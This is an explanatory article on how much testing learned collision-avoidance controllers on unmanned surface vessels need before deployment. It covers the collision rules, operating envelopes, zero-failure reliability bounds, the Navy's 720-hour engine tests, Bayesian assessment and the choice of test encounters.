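# How Much Testing Is Enough Before Learned Control Systems Are Deployed on Unmanned Vessels

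## Learned controllers on unmanned vessels, and the decision to deploy them

An unmanned surface vessel (USV) is a boat or ship that operates with no crew aboard. People steer some USVs by remote control from shore or another ship, others run on their own control software, and many combine the two. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, uses the wider term "maritime autonomous surface ship" for a ship that can to some degree operate independently of human interaction. This definition, which Shipping Telegraph's *IMO adopts first ever global code for autonomous ships* reproduces, also covers ships with people on board.

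Sea Hunter and Seahawk are two of the best-known American unmanned vessels. According to the U.S. Navy's *Medium Unmanned Surface Vessel (MUSV)* fact sheet, each is about 41 metres long and displaces 142 tonnes at full load, and the Navy uses them as prototypes to work out how such vessels can serve alongside crewed warships. The fact sheet does not explain how the software picks a course, or whether engineers wrote it as rules or trained it on data. Most public accounts of unmanned vessels in service also omit these details.

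A learned controller is control software whose behaviour engineers fitted to data or simulated experience instead of writing it out, and this difference matters for testing. Someone has to decide that the controller has been tested enough before it controls a ship at sea with nobody aboard, but no test programme can cover every combination of traffic, weather and equipment faults that the ship will meet.

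### Perception, planning and control

Engineers usually split a vessel's autonomy into three layers. Perception uses raw signals to work out where the vessel is, what is near it, and how those things are moving. Planning chooses the route from one port or patrol area to the next, as well as the manoeuvres needed to respond to nearby traffic, such as a tanker crossing ahead. Control turns an ordered heading and speed into rudder angle and engine power.

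Any of these layers can use learning. In perception, a neural network trained on labelled images can pick out a buoy or a kayak in a camera image. Ships are easier to find because radar gives their positions and most large ones broadcast their own through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), a radio transponder. The AIS carriage rule in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026) covers ships of 300 gross tonnage and upwards on international voyages, cargo ships of 500 and upwards on domestic ones, and passenger ships of any size, so a yacht or a small fishing boat may not broadcast its position, and radar can miss it too.

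Control is mostly conventional, often using a PID controller, a decades-old formula that adjusts the rudder based on the current heading error, its accumulated total and its rate of change. Researchers have also used learned controllers at this level, mainly on small boats and in test basins.

The hard deployment question concerns the planner, because it determines whether, when and which way the vessel turns for another ship. *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (2026), a review of the field, divides collision-avoidance methods into model-based ones, which calculate a manoeuvre from explicit descriptions of ship motion and encounter geometry, and learning-based ones, which infer a manoeuvre from data or simulated encounters. A test that gives the planner perfect positions for every other ship evaluates only the planner, and the vessel could still hit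 a boat that its perception layer fails to report.

Consider a hypothetical 50-metre USV worth 40 million dollars. It has ordinary radar tracking and an ordinary autopilot, but a policy trained by reinforcement learning chooses its collision-avoidance manoeuvres. All the figures are invented, though the size is realistic. The vessel is a little longer than Sea Hunter and a little shorter than the 180-foot Marauder and the 190-foot ROMULUS, which Richards's *Prototype Warfare* lists among the entrants in the US Navy's 2026 medium-vessel trials.

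### How reinforcement learning produces a policy

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error, usually in simulation. At each step the software receives an observation, takes an action and gets a numerical reward. The policy is the rule that assigns a probability π(*a*|*o*) to each possible action *a*, given an observation *o*. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the average total reward over a whole simulated voyage.

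*Sim2Sea* (Cui, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) is a maritime example with each of these parts. The observation combines satellite positioning, radar, AIS and nautical charts. The action is one of eighteen changes of heading, spread evenly round the compass. The reward rises with progress towards the destination and falls sharply for collisions and for crossing a boundary. A simulated voyage ends when the vessel arrives, hits something or runs out of time. After each batch of voyages, the training algorithm makes the actions that turned out better than expected more likely and the others less likely, and it limits how far one update can change the policy.

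Very little of this specifies how the vessel should behave towards other traffic. Nobody writes an instruction such as "turn to starboard for a ship dead ahead". Many developers add reward terms for obeying the traffic rules, but the controller still learns whichever manoeuvres happened to score well in the training voyages.

Practical systems also tend to combine learned and conventional components. Cui and colleagues put conventional PID control underneath the learned policy, and they exclude headings that a geometric calculation marks as unsafe before the policy can select them. The calculation uses the velocity obstacle, which is the set of velocities at which a vessel would collide with another that held its course and speed. A tester who is told that a vessel uses a learned controller therefore still needs to ask which decisions the learned part makes.

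### What changes when nobody wrote the rules

*Intelligent Sailing Model for Open Sea Navigation* (Krasowski, Schärdinger and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner that, unlike a learned controller, follows explicitly written rules. The code checks whether two vessels will collide within a set time if both hold their velocity. If so, it classifies the encounter from the other vessel's position and heading, and places waypoints for the manoeuvre that the traffic rules prescribe. A separate controller steers through them. A reviewer can read all of this line by line and predict what the vessel will do.

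Readable code does not prove that a controller is safe. Krasowski and colleagues tested 4,049 critical traffic scenarios. They report that no vessels collided and about 97 percent reached their goals, but every vessel in that traffic was running their model. They built the model to supply realistic traffic for other people's simulations, left out the rule on safe speed and the last-minute emergency manoeuvre, and claim no guarantees. Readable code does make it easier to find out what the software does, including where it is wrong.

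A trained network's behaviour depends on thousands or millions of numerical weights, and reading them does not show what the network will do in a given encounter. The practical way to find out is to run that encounter.

A learned controller can also change its action abruptly between inputs that look the same to a person. Suppose the 50-metre vessel meets a ship ahead, and its policy scores a turn to starboard at 0.41 and a turn to port at 0.40. If the vessel follows the top score, a radar error of a few metres can reverse its turn. Written rules have switching points as well. In the model of Krasowski and colleagues, an angle, usually 5 or 10 degrees, separates a head-on meeting from a crossing one. The engineer knows that angle and can test on both sides of it, but has to search for a network's switching points because they are set by training.

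Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues (2025), in *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning*, stress that the mix of training scenarios determines which behaviours a controller can learn. Adding scenarios to fix one fault changes weights that every other behaviour depends on, so earlier test results describe only the controller as it was before retraining. Vasanthan, van de Merwe and colleagues (2025), in *The Challenges of Building Trust in Autonomous Navigation Systems*, raise the same concern from the tester's side. They work at DNV, a classification society, which inspects ships and certifies them against technical standards. They write that software updates will arrive throughout a ship's life, that their effect on overall behaviour is hard to predict, and that current European equipment rules do not explicitly require new software tests after a change. A system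 that keeps learning in service is a greater problem, because it can drift away from what the assessors approved even without an update. Freezing the weights before release prevents this drift but does not solve the problem of later updates.

There are two fair arguments for using learned controllers, though neither makes them easier to approve. Cui and colleagues argue that rule-based planners become indecisive or overcautious when several vessels converge, or when ships and breakwaters together leave the vessel little room. Müller and colleagues note that failures found in testing can be used directly for further training, whereas it is hard to adapt a classical controller directly from such examples.

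### The traffic rules, and why they resist a pass mark

The International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea (COLREGs) apply to every vessel at sea, crewed or not. *NOAA's Navigation Rules* (2026), the text the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration prints for mariners, shows that much of the COLREGs depends on judgement.

Some duties apply all the time. Rule 5 requires a proper lookout "by sight and hearing" and by every other suitable means. Rule 6 requires a safe speed, at which the vessel can avoid a collision or stop in time given the visibility, traffic, sea and its own handling. Under Rule 7, if there is any doubt about whether a risk of collision exists, the vessel must assume that it does. It must also assume a risk when an approaching ship's compass bearing hardly changes.

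The duties in an encounter depend on its geometry:

- Head-on: two power-driven vessels (those under engine power) meet on opposite or nearly opposite courses, and both turn to starboard.
- Crossing: the vessel that has the other on her own starboard side gives way, and avoids passing ahead of the other if she can.
- Overtaking: a vessel that comes up from more than 22.5 degrees behind the other's beam (the line straight out from her side) keeps clear until she is well past.

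The give-way vessel must act early and substantially, while the stand-on vessel holds its course and speed. The stand-on vessel may act once it becomes apparent that the give-way vessel is failing to act, and it must act once the give-way vessel alone can no longer prevent the collision. A controller therefore has to judge what another ship's crew is about to do, and changing course or speed too early or too late can be a fault.

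The encounter duties apply only to vessels in sight of one another, which the COLREGs define as visual sight. In fog, a different rule applies and there is no stand-on vessel. A USV that navigates only by radar and AIS has no direct way to tell which duties apply.

The wording of the rules also leaves room for judgment. Action must be taken "in ample time", be "readily apparent" to the other vessel and respect "good seamanship". Rule 2 adds that following the rules does not excuse neglecting a precaution required by the ordinary practice of seamen, and that special circumstances may make it necessary to depart from the rules to avoid immediate danger. Vasanthan and colleagues note that the drafters kept such terms flexible so that they would fit many situations.

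Grading thousands of simulated encounters by computer requires numerical criteria. Müller and colleagues supply them with a formula in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must happen and by when. If an encounter lasts longer than a time *t*ₚ, the give-way vessel must make the required turn within a further time *t*ₘ and be off the collision course within twice *t*ₘ. The test is usable, but the COLREGs specify neither time, so someone had to choose both. A policy can score perfectly against the formula and still seem rude or alarming to an experienced captain. It may also lose marks for breaking a rule to escape immediate danger, which Rule 2 allows. The formula covers only the duties of a give-way vessel with one other ship nearby.

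### Built to specification, fit for the use, workable for its users

Testers distinguish three kinds of checking, and the word "tested" often leaves unclear which took place. Verification checks whether the system meets its specification. Validation checks whether a system that meets the specification is fit for its intended use. Operational testing checks whether the system works for the people who will run it, with their training, communications and maintenance.

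The invented vessel could pass verification and still fail validation or an operational test. Its specification might require it to pass other ships at half a nautical mile or more, and ten thousand simulated encounters could verify that it does. Near a ferry route, that distance might still be so close that ferry captains turn away and create a new conflict. The vessel would then fail validation because the specification itself was wrong. Even if it passed both verification and validation, a remote supervisor with four vessels on the screen might override a correct manoeuvre because the display doesn't explain it. Only an operational test with real supervisors would expose that problem.

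Different people tend to do these jobs. Vasanthan and colleagues list developers, quality-assurance testers, user-acceptance testers and independent third parties, who check compliance and may treat the system as a black box, judging only its behaviour. These third parties would learn little from examining the internals of a learned policy.

Users often become involved in testing late. Richards separates evaluation, which asks whether a prototype satisfies a requirement, from experimentation, which asks whether experience with the prototype should change the requirement. He cites a January 2026 finding by the Government Accountability Office, the auditor of the US Congress, that the fleet organisations responsible for ship operations are inconsistently involved in planning operational tests. Without them, a trial can confirm that a ship meets its contract requirements without showing whether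 those requirements were sensible.

### The operating envelope

Approval is always limited to an operating envelope, the stated limits of place, traffic, weather, speed and supervision within which a system may work. Vasanthan and colleagues call this the operational design domain, a term also common in work on self-driving cars. An early envelope for the 50-metre vessel might require it to stay more than 12 nautical miles from land and travel at no more than 15 knots, with at most five other vessels within six miles, visibility above three miles, waves below 2.5 metres, and a remote supervisor able to take over within a minute.

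A narrow operating envelope reduces what the tests have to cover, so it is the usual first step. This approach works only if the vessel can detect that it is leaving the envelope and respond safely. Fog or a fishing fleet crossing the patrol area can put the vessel outside the approved conditions.

Test results also apply only to a limited range of conditions, often narrower than the intended use. The experiments of Müller and colleagues involve two power-driven vessels on the open sea, and the traffic model of Krasowski and colleagues also assumes open sea and only power-driven vessels. Real waters also contain sailing boats and boats with nets out, to which a power-driven vessel must normally give way. Good results from either study provide little evidence of how a controller would perform among them.

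### Four things to name before asking how much is enough

We can judge whether a controller has had enough testing only after specifying its use, the failure to be avoided, the confidence wanted and the alternative to using it. The same controller on the same hull can be ready under one set of these conditions and far from ready under another, as two invented assignments for the 50-metre vessel show.

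| | Survey work far offshore | Transit of a busy strait |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Slow runs in light traffic, one supervisor per vessel | 15 knots among ferries and tankers, one supervisor for four vessels |
| Failure to be avoided | Loss of the vessel | Any collision, or any manoeuvre that forces another ship into danger |
| Confidence wanted | 90 percent that the rate is below one in 10,000 hours | 99 percent that the rate is below one in 100,000 hours |
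| Alternative | A chartered survey ship with a crew | The same hull under remote control |

The definition of failure can make a bad policy look good. If only collisions count, a policy that stops the vessel whenever it detects another ship scores well, even though it is useless and a nuisance to the ships behind. If only the loss of the 40-million-dollar vessel counts, a policy that saves it by forcing a fishing boat onto rocks also scores well.

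Confidence in a learned controller depends on how it handles rare events. Vasanthan and colleagues describe the possible situations as a curve with a long tail. Those at the head are likely to occur within months of operation, and testing has to find them before deployment. Those far along the tail occur perhaps once in a hundred years. Testing can stop at the point on the curve where the residual risk becomes acceptable. Test results can show how far along the curve a programme has got, but an accountable person has to decide where that point is.

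The factor people most often leave out of the decision to deploy is the alternative to the learned controller. IMO (2026) says that its new code for autonomous ships aims at safety standards equivalent to those of conventional ships, which makes a crewed ship the benchmark. Vasanthan and colleagues warn that nobody has measured this benchmark well, because human behaviour on the bridge is hard to quantify. For many owners, the realistic alternative is something other than a crewed ship, such as a remote operator whose satellite link drops out or a rule-based planner on the same hull. A test programme cannot show which option is safer unless it runs the alternative through the same encounters as the learned controller.

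## What hours at sea without a failure can prove

The case for an unmanned vessel often opens with its failure-free exposure, meaning the hours, miles or runs it has completed without the kind of failure the testers are counting. A clean record rules out some failure rates, and which ones depends on the length of the record and the confidence wanted.

### The zero-failure bound

Assume that a vessel fails at a constant average rate of λ failures per hour, and that a quiet hour makes the next one neither safer nor more dangerous. The probability that it runs for *T* hours without failing is then e^(−λ*T*). A tester who wants confidence *C*, say 95 percent, looks for the rate at which a clean record would have had only a 1 − *C* chance of happening:

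e^(−λ*T*) = 1 − *C*, so λ = −ln(1 − *C*) / *T*

Any higher rate would have made the clean record less likely still, so the tester rejects all of them. The mean time between failures is 1/λ, which gives it a lower bound of

*T* / (−ln(1 − *C*))

If a system runs without a failure, dividing its hours at sea by about 3 gives a lower bound on its mean time between failures at 95 percent confidence. The divisor is 2.3 at 90 percent confidence and 4.6 at 99 percent.

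Some tests are scored as pass or fail instead of in hours. If each run passes with probability *R*, independently of the others, the probability of *n* straight passes is *R*ⁿ. By the same reasoning, *n* straight passes show with confidence *C* that *R* is at least (1 − *C*)^(1/*n*).

As Zhao, Salako and colleagues explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), 95 percent confidence means that if the true failure rate were worse than the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would have been at most 5 percent. This describes how likely the test is to expose a bad vessel, and it isn't the probability that this particular vessel is good.

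A failure during the trial raises the price of the claim. With *k* failures in *T* hours, the tester solves

e^(−*m*) (1 + *m* + *m*²/2! + … + *m*ᵏ/*k*!) = 1 − *C*

for *m*, and the upper bound on the failure rate is *m*/*T*. At 95 percent confidence, *m* is 3.0 with no failures, 4.7 with one and 6.3 with two. Showing a rate of at most one failure in 10,000 hours therefore takes about 30,000 hours if nothing fails, 47,000 with one failure and 63,000 with two. The tester has to fix the length of the trial beforehand. Extending it after every failure until the numbers come out right gives a bad vessel extra chances to pass.

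The hypothetical 50-metre vessel had two possible assignments. For the offshore survey work, its owner wanted 90 percent confidence that the failure rate was below one in 10,000 hours, which takes about 23,000 failure-free hours, or a little over two and a half years of continuous running. For the busy strait, 99 percent confidence that the rate is below one in 100,000 hours takes about 460,000 failure-free hours, or more than 52 years. Ten identical vessels running at once could accumulate those hours in a little over five years.

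### The Navy's 720-hour engine tests

In the defence authorization act for 2021, Congress required engine systems for the US Navy's planned Large Unmanned Surface Vessel to run for 720 continuous hours, or thirty days, before the vessel could enter formal development. The first to pass was a Caterpillar generator engine on land in Chesapeake, Virginia, in what the U.S. Navy (2023) called a "no touch" demonstration. After 100 hours of pre-testing, nobody could intervene or do preventive or corrective maintenance until the 720 hours were up. The U.S. Navy (2024) later added that an engine system passed only if it showed no failure or issue that would require maintenance of any kind during thirty days on an unmanned ship. Six industry teams had passed by December 2024, when the U.S. Navy (2024) announced the last of the tests.

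| Team | Machinery that completed 720 hours |
|---|---|
| Bollinger, with Carter Machinery | Caterpillar 3512C generator engine |
| Fincantieri Marinette Marine, with Carter Machinery | Caterpillar 3516 propulsion diesel, with its oil and fuel systems |
| Gibbs & Cox, with Southwest Research Institute | Cummins QSK95 diesel and an ABB generator |
| HII, with the US Coast Guard | MTU 20V 4000 M93L propulsion diesel |
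| L3Harris | Cummins QSK60 propulsion diesel and QSM11 generator set |
| Austal USA, with Precise Power Systems | MTU 8V4000M24S engine |

With *T* = 720 hours and *C* = 95 percent, one pass shows a mean time between failures of at least 240 hours, or ten days. An engine with a mean of 240 hours would survive another 720 hours only once in twenty attempts. The formula for runs gives the same result. After one pass, a team can be 95 percent confident only that the chance of passing again is at least 5 percent. To show 90 percent reliability over 720 hours at the same confidence, the team would need 29 straight passes, or almost 21,000 hours on the test stand. If one run failed, it would need 45 passes out of 46.

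Nobody expects a production marine diesel to break down every ten days, because operators have run other copies of these engines for years. That experience is good evidence, but it comes from outside the test. Pooling the six passes in six runs would show a reliability of at least 61 percent only if all six systems shared one failure rate, and they are different machines from different makers.

The bound also depends on how many attempts each team made. An engine with a mean time between failures of 240 hours will eventually complete a 720-hour run if its team can keep restarting the test after each failure. Austal's testing, at a site in Utah, ran from 19 June to 5 September 2024, about eleven weeks for a thirty-day demonstration, though setup and pre-testing may well account for the difference. The Navy's announcements don't include the number of abandoned starts for any team, which a reader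 needs to apply the formula. One pass establishes that one example of a system completed the thirty-day demonstration once, which is a narrower result than the Navy's conclusion that the systems are "mature enough to power an unmanned ship for 30 days".

All of this concerns machinery. An engine can run on a stand for thirty days before anyone has written the software that will steer the ship. Seapower reported that Rear Admiral Casey Moton, then head of the Navy's unmanned vessel programmes, described machinery reliability and the testing of perception and autonomy as separate parts of the work.

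The law also treats engines and navigation software separately. In December 2025 Congress repealed the 2021 engine rule and wrote a new one, which the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Large Unmanned Surface Vessels (USVs)* (2026) reproduces. Contracts for medium and large USVs must now include a 720-hour demonstration of the main propulsion system or the electrical system, on land or at sea, and the Navy may not accept delivery until its Secretary certifies that the demonstration succeeded. The new rule has no equivalent for navigation software. Congress had covered that in another part of the 2021 act, *FY2021 NDAA, Division A, Title II, Section 227* (2021), which counted autonomous navigation and contact avoidance among a vessel's critical subsystems. The section set no number of hours for demonstrating these subsystems, but before buying a vessel with research money, the Secretary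 had to certify that they had been demonstrated in representative form and that they met the required performance threshold or there was a plan to reach it.

Builders now measure themselves against the 720-hour figure. Marine Link's *Blue Water Surpasses 1000 Hours of Ocean-Based Testing* (2026) reports that Blue Water Autonomy ran its propulsion system at sea for more than 1,000 hours on a 100-foot vessel, with the salt, motion and changing loads that a test stand lacks. The article doesn't give the number of failures. With no failures, 1,000 hours would support a mean time between failures of about 330 hours, but three failures would lower that to about 130 hours.

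### Why testing runs out

Software engineers worked through the consequences of this arithmetic a generation ago. In 1993 Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, began with an awkward point: software does not wear out, and the same program in the same state gives the same answer every time, so it is odd to speak of its failure rate. Their reply was that the outside world supplies the randomness. If each input has a probability *p* of triggering a failure and *K* inputs arrive every hour, the chance of at least one failure in *t* hours is

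1 − (1 − *p*)^(*Kt*), or very nearly 1 − e^(−*Ktp*)

This is the constant-rate model again, with λ equal to *Kp*. It fits a learned controller with frozen weights just as well, because traffic and weather still vary.

"The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software" was written by two NASA researchers with aircraft in mind. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight has a mean time to failure of about ten billion hours. Testing one copy until it failed would take over a million years on average. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years.

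Butler and Finelli also examined a popular shortcut, the reliability growth model, which extrapolates from the faults that testers have already found and removed. They fitted one to data from an earlier experiment. On the fitted trend, the program they analyzed in detail would meet the aircraft target once testers had removed 23 faults, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, found the same pattern at far more modest levels of reliability. When one command-and-control system had failed 40 times in testing, its total running time was about 22 times the mean time to failure it had reached. After 130 failures, the total was about 70 times the mean. Testing finds the faults that cause frequent errors first, and the remaining faults cause errors less and less often. In some large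 systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recall that requirements of less than one failure in a billion hours prompted the 1993 paper.

In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation study, Kalra and Paddock (2016) used the classical method set out above to calculate how many miles a self-driving car would have to drive to support a given claim about its safety. For a rate of one death in 100 million miles, which is close to the record of American drivers, the car would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death, or about 470 million with one death.

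Unmanned vessels are in a better position than this literature might suggest. Butler and Finelli call a system ultrareliable if it fails less than once in ten million hours, and they call rates between that and one failure in 1,000 hours "moderate". Both targets for the 50-metre vessel are in the moderate range. A trial of 30,000 hours without a failure would be expensive for a small fleet, but achievable. A single vessel could not run enough hours to demonstrate the strait target, and even ten would find it difficult, since the same software would have to stay in use for more than five years.

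Regulators in other industries have mostly worked around the problem. Littlewood and Strigini describe civil aviation guidance that set no numerical limit for software errors, because its drafters trusted none of the available methods of estimating them. They also describe British nuclear guidance that never let designers assume safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. Designers who needed higher reliability had to add separate safety mechanisms. IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronics, recommends statistical testing. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard's drafters recommend it most strongly at the most demanding safety level, while acknowledging how hard it is to demonstrate very high reliability that way.

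### What prior knowledge adds

Bayesian statistics uses what engineers knew before the trial, which the bounds so far leave out. Based on this knowledge, the assessor assigns a probability to each possible failure rate. These probabilities are called the prior. The assessor then multiplies each one by the probability that its failure rate would have produced the observed record, and rescales the results so that they add up to one.

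Littlewood and Strigini prefer this approach because it gives the probability of the event people care about, the next failure. They show that, for an assessor who starts with no knowledge, the chance of surviving another *t* hours after *t*₀ hours without a failure is *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*). An engine that has run for 720 hours without a failure therefore has an even chance of running for another 720, which is still weak grounds for sending a ship to sea. This is much higher than the 5 percent from the classical calculation because it averages over all the possible failure rates, whereas the classical calculation uses the worst rate that the test failed to exclude.

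Prior knowledge helps more when it narrows the possibilities. Suppose engineers believe that a vessel fails either once in 10,000 hours or once in 500, perhaps because everything depends on one suspected fault, and consider the two equally likely. The probability of completing 720 hours without a failure is e^(−0.072), or 93 percent, at the better rate and e^(−1.44), or 24 percent, at the worse. If the vessel does complete them without a failure, the probability that it has the better rate rises from 50 percent to 0.93 / (0.93 + 0.24), or about 80 percent.

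Thirty days without a failure made a real difference in that example only because the engineers had ruled out every rate between the two. If the feared rate is one failure in 5,000 hours instead of one in 500, the same thirty days raise their belief in the lower rate from 50 to 52 percent. If they keep the original pair of rates but start with only 10 percent belief in the lower one, they finish at 30 percent. Without failures, the result depends mostly on the prior, so two assessors can reach opposite decisions from the same log.

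Strigini, Zhao, Bishop and colleagues have developed conservative Bayesian inference to deal with this. Assessors state only as much of the prior as they can defend, and the method finds the prior that fits those statements and gives the least confidence in the claim. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to cars, in a version that also handles trials with occasional failures. The 2020 paper extended it to failure rates that change, for instance when the software is updated.

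In the version for a constant failure rate, the assessor names a target rate ε that the engineers aimed for, and a confidence θ that they achieved it. The claim to be proved is a less demanding rate, *p*. When the trial produces no failures, the worst prior puts probability θ exactly on the target and all the rest just above *p*, where a vessel that breaks the claim has the best chance of a clean record. In hours of running, the confidence that the true rate is no worse than *p* is then at least

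θe^(−ε*T*) / (θe^(−ε*T*) + (1 − θ)e^(−*pT*))

Suppose the claim is one failure in 10,000 hours at 95 percent confidence, and the engineers aimed for one in 100,000. The hours needed depend heavily on θ:

| Prior confidence that the vessel meets its target | Clean hours needed |
|---|---|
| 50 percent | 32,700 |
| 80 percent | 17,300 |
| 90 percent | 8,300 |
| 95 percent | None |

If the assessor starts with 50 percent confidence in the claim, the method needs more hours than the classical formula, but at 95 percent it needs none because the assessor already believed the claim before testing. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) reports that fairly high prior confidence could likewise reduce the testing needed for cars to a feasible amount. Whether 8,300 hours is enough for this vessel depends on how the assessor arrived at a prior confidence of 90 percent.

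One possible source is a track record. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded in all of its *n* previous uses, and nothing else is known about it, the probability of success next time is (*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2). Eight successes give 90 percent. But success means that each earlier controller met its target of one failure in 100,000 hours, and the classical formula requires 300,000 hours without a failure to show that for one controller at 95 percent confidence. Any developer of learned ship controllers is unlikely to have such a record. The eight controllers would also have to be similar to the ninth, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity for software.

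Zhao and colleagues instead base the prior on confidence in the parts of the vehicle that do not learn. Engineers cannot yet prove that a self-driving car's core functions are correct, but they may be able to use ordinary methods to verify a simple safety subsystem that stops the car. A vessel's run-time monitor, separate software that overrides the controller when it is about to break a limit, could serve the same purpose. The argument is weaker at sea. A ship takes far longer to stop than a car, and one that stops in a busy strait obstructs other vessels, so the monitor has to make many navigational decisions itself, which makes it harder to verify.

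### What the formulas take for granted

The assumption of a constant failure rate does not fit engines or controllers very well. Weak engine parts tend to fail early, which is a reason for 100 hours of pre-testing, and sound parts eventually wear out. A thirty-day run is too short to reveal that a seal will fail after 3,000 hours. A frozen network does not wear out, but its failure rate can still change as salt builds up on the camera housings and winter brings rougher seas. Butler and Finelli observe that a failure rate takes even more testing to establish if it changes during a mission, because the tester has to estimate it separately for each stage.

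Failures also cluster. A controller that misjudges one ship in fog will probably misjudge the next, so a hundred hours in one spell of calm weather are weaker evidence of reliability than a hundred hours spread through the year. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) allow for this by treating the chance that a run fails when the previous one failed as a separate unknown.

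Test results apply only to the software version that produced them. Littlewood and Strigini see no way to regain confidence after a repair except to run the software for a long time again. If the owner of the 50-metre vessel updates its controller every six weeks, each vessel can collect about 1,000 hours on any one version, so gathering 30,000 hours before the next update would take thirty vessels at sea without a break.

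This problem has partial solutions. Zhao and colleagues suggest that if a fixed safety subsystem catches most of the learned part's mistakes, the failure rate of the whole vehicle may stay roughly constant while the learned part changes. They offer this only as a first approximation, since retraining also changes which mistakes the subsystem has to catch. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) lists recent methods for carrying evidence across an update, but an assessor who cannot justify their assumptions about improvement has to start counting failure-free hours from zero again.

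The formulas also count only the failures that somebody notices. Everyone notices when an engine stops, but when an unmanned vessel turns across the bow of a fishing boat and the fisherman swerves, the near miss may go unreported. If the owner's logs record only half of such events, supporting a given claim takes twice as many hours without a recorded failure.

Human supervision makes failures harder to count. If a remote supervisor overrides the controller and nothing goes wrong, the log cannot show whether the controller would have caused a collision. Salako and Muhammad discuss the same difficulty with automatic braking in cars, where a safe outcome does not prove that the braking was necessary, and an assessor has to reconstruct from earlier data what would have happened without it. Their main finding is that records showing that a failure happened, but not which kind, can lead to dangerously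 optimistic claims even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. A vessel's log should therefore distinguish needless turns from missed ones. A falling number of overrides cannot replace this analysis, and Zhao and colleagues argue against basing safety claims for cars on that trend.

### Miles in empty water

For a learned planner, the most troublesome premise is that the trial resembles the intended use. Saildrone, an American company that owns and operates USVs for its customers, has one of the largest claimed records of exposure. In a court complaint over its exclusion from the Navy's medium-vessel competition, it claims more than 2.5 million nautical miles since 2012, Military Times reported. If there had been no failures over that distance, the zero-failure formula would give a lower bound of about 830,000 nautical miles between failures.

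That bound would mean little for collision avoidance. The claimed total comes with no count of failures. It also spans some fourteen years and more than 70 vessels, and software seldom stays the same for that long. Most importantly, a mile is the wrong unit, because a collision-avoidance planner is really tested when another ship is near, and the total does not show how often that happened.

Suppose, for illustration, that Saildrone's vessels had one encounter that called for a decision every 1,000 miles. The 2.5 million miles would then contain 2,500 encounters. If one controller had handled them all well, the formula for runs would show, at 95 percent confidence, that it mishandles no more than about one encounter in 830. That rate is respectable for the open ocean, but a vessel that meets twenty ships on each transit of a strait could still mishandle an encounter about every 42 transits.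 Even this estimate is generous, because it treats meeting a lone freighter on a steady course as equivalent to meeting three ferries and a tug.

Endurance records have the same weakness. Shephard Media's *SOF Week 2026* (2026) describes an eight-day (192-hour) mission off the coast of California by a T38 Devil Ray, a USV made by Maritime Tactical Systems. With nobody aboard and no escort or chase boat, it travelled about 400 nautical miles into the Pacific, held its position for long periods and returned autonomously. The round trip of about 800 nautical miles averages only about four knots, so the vessel must have spent much of the mission waiting or running slowly.

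This is useful evidence that the boat's engines, power supply and navigation can work together for a week without help. Counted as a single run without failure, it supports a mean time between failures of at least 64 hours. It is weak evidence of how the boat handles traffic, since a boat holding position far offshore may go days without meeting another vessel, and the published account does not give the number of encounters.

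More sea time of the same kind adds little evidence about situations the vessels rarely meet. If a fleet logs 30,000 hours without a failure and spends 1 percent of them near other ships, it has 300 hours of evidence about traffic, enough to support a mean time between failures there of only 100 hours. The fleet's owner can wait for difficult encounters to happen in service, or arrange them in simulation or with cooperating boats. Arranging them is much faster, but their frequency no longer matches service, so the tester cannot take a failure rate per hour at sea directly from the results.

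## Choosing which encounters to test

A tester who arranges encounters instead of waiting for them has to decide which ones to arrange. Progress then depends on how much of the operating envelope the tests have covered and whether they included the situations that the controller handles badly, rather than on the number of hours tested.

There are too many possible encounters to test them all. If two other ships are near the hypothetical 50-metre vessel, and both are described by bearing, heading, speed and range, which can each take ten values, then one ship has 10⁴ possible starting states and the pair has 10⁸. Five sea states and four levels of visibility bring the total to two billion encounters. At ten minutes each, they would take about 38,000 years at sea, or about 380 years on one processor running a simulator 100 times faster than real time.

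A thousand processors would cut that to less than five months, which a navy could afford, but two billion is far too low a count. A third ship would multiply it by 10,000. The count also assumes that the other ships never change course or speed. If each of the two could hold its course, turn to port or turn to starboard at five separate moments, it would have 3⁵, or 243, possible sequences, and the total would reach about 118 trillion. The grid is also coarse, because its ten bearings are 36 degrees apart, but a learned policy can switch from a starboard turn to a port turn within a fraction of a degree.

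### Written sets, recorded traffic and even spacing

The simplest selection is a fixed set based on the traffic rules, covering head-on meetings, crossings from either side, overtaking and being overtaken. A careful author includes each encounter twice, once with the other ship obeying the rules and once with it breaking them, and adds borderline cases such as the angle at which a crossing becomes a head-on meeting. The set is a good check after a software update. Because the encounters stay the same, a drop in a score probably means the update broke something.

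*Risk-based implementation of COLREGs for autonomous surface vehicles using deep reinforcement learning* (2021) reports tests of a learned controller in three encounters (head-on, crossing from starboard and crossing from port). The controller behaved correctly in all 100 slightly varied episodes of each. By the formula for straight passes, 100 successes show with 95 percent confidence that the controller handles at least 97 percent of episodes generated in the same way. They give no evidence about a crossing with a second ship astern, and the study warns that the good behaviour may not carry over to more complex situations. Developers who see the same encounters after every update will also end up tuning the software to them, even if unintentionally.

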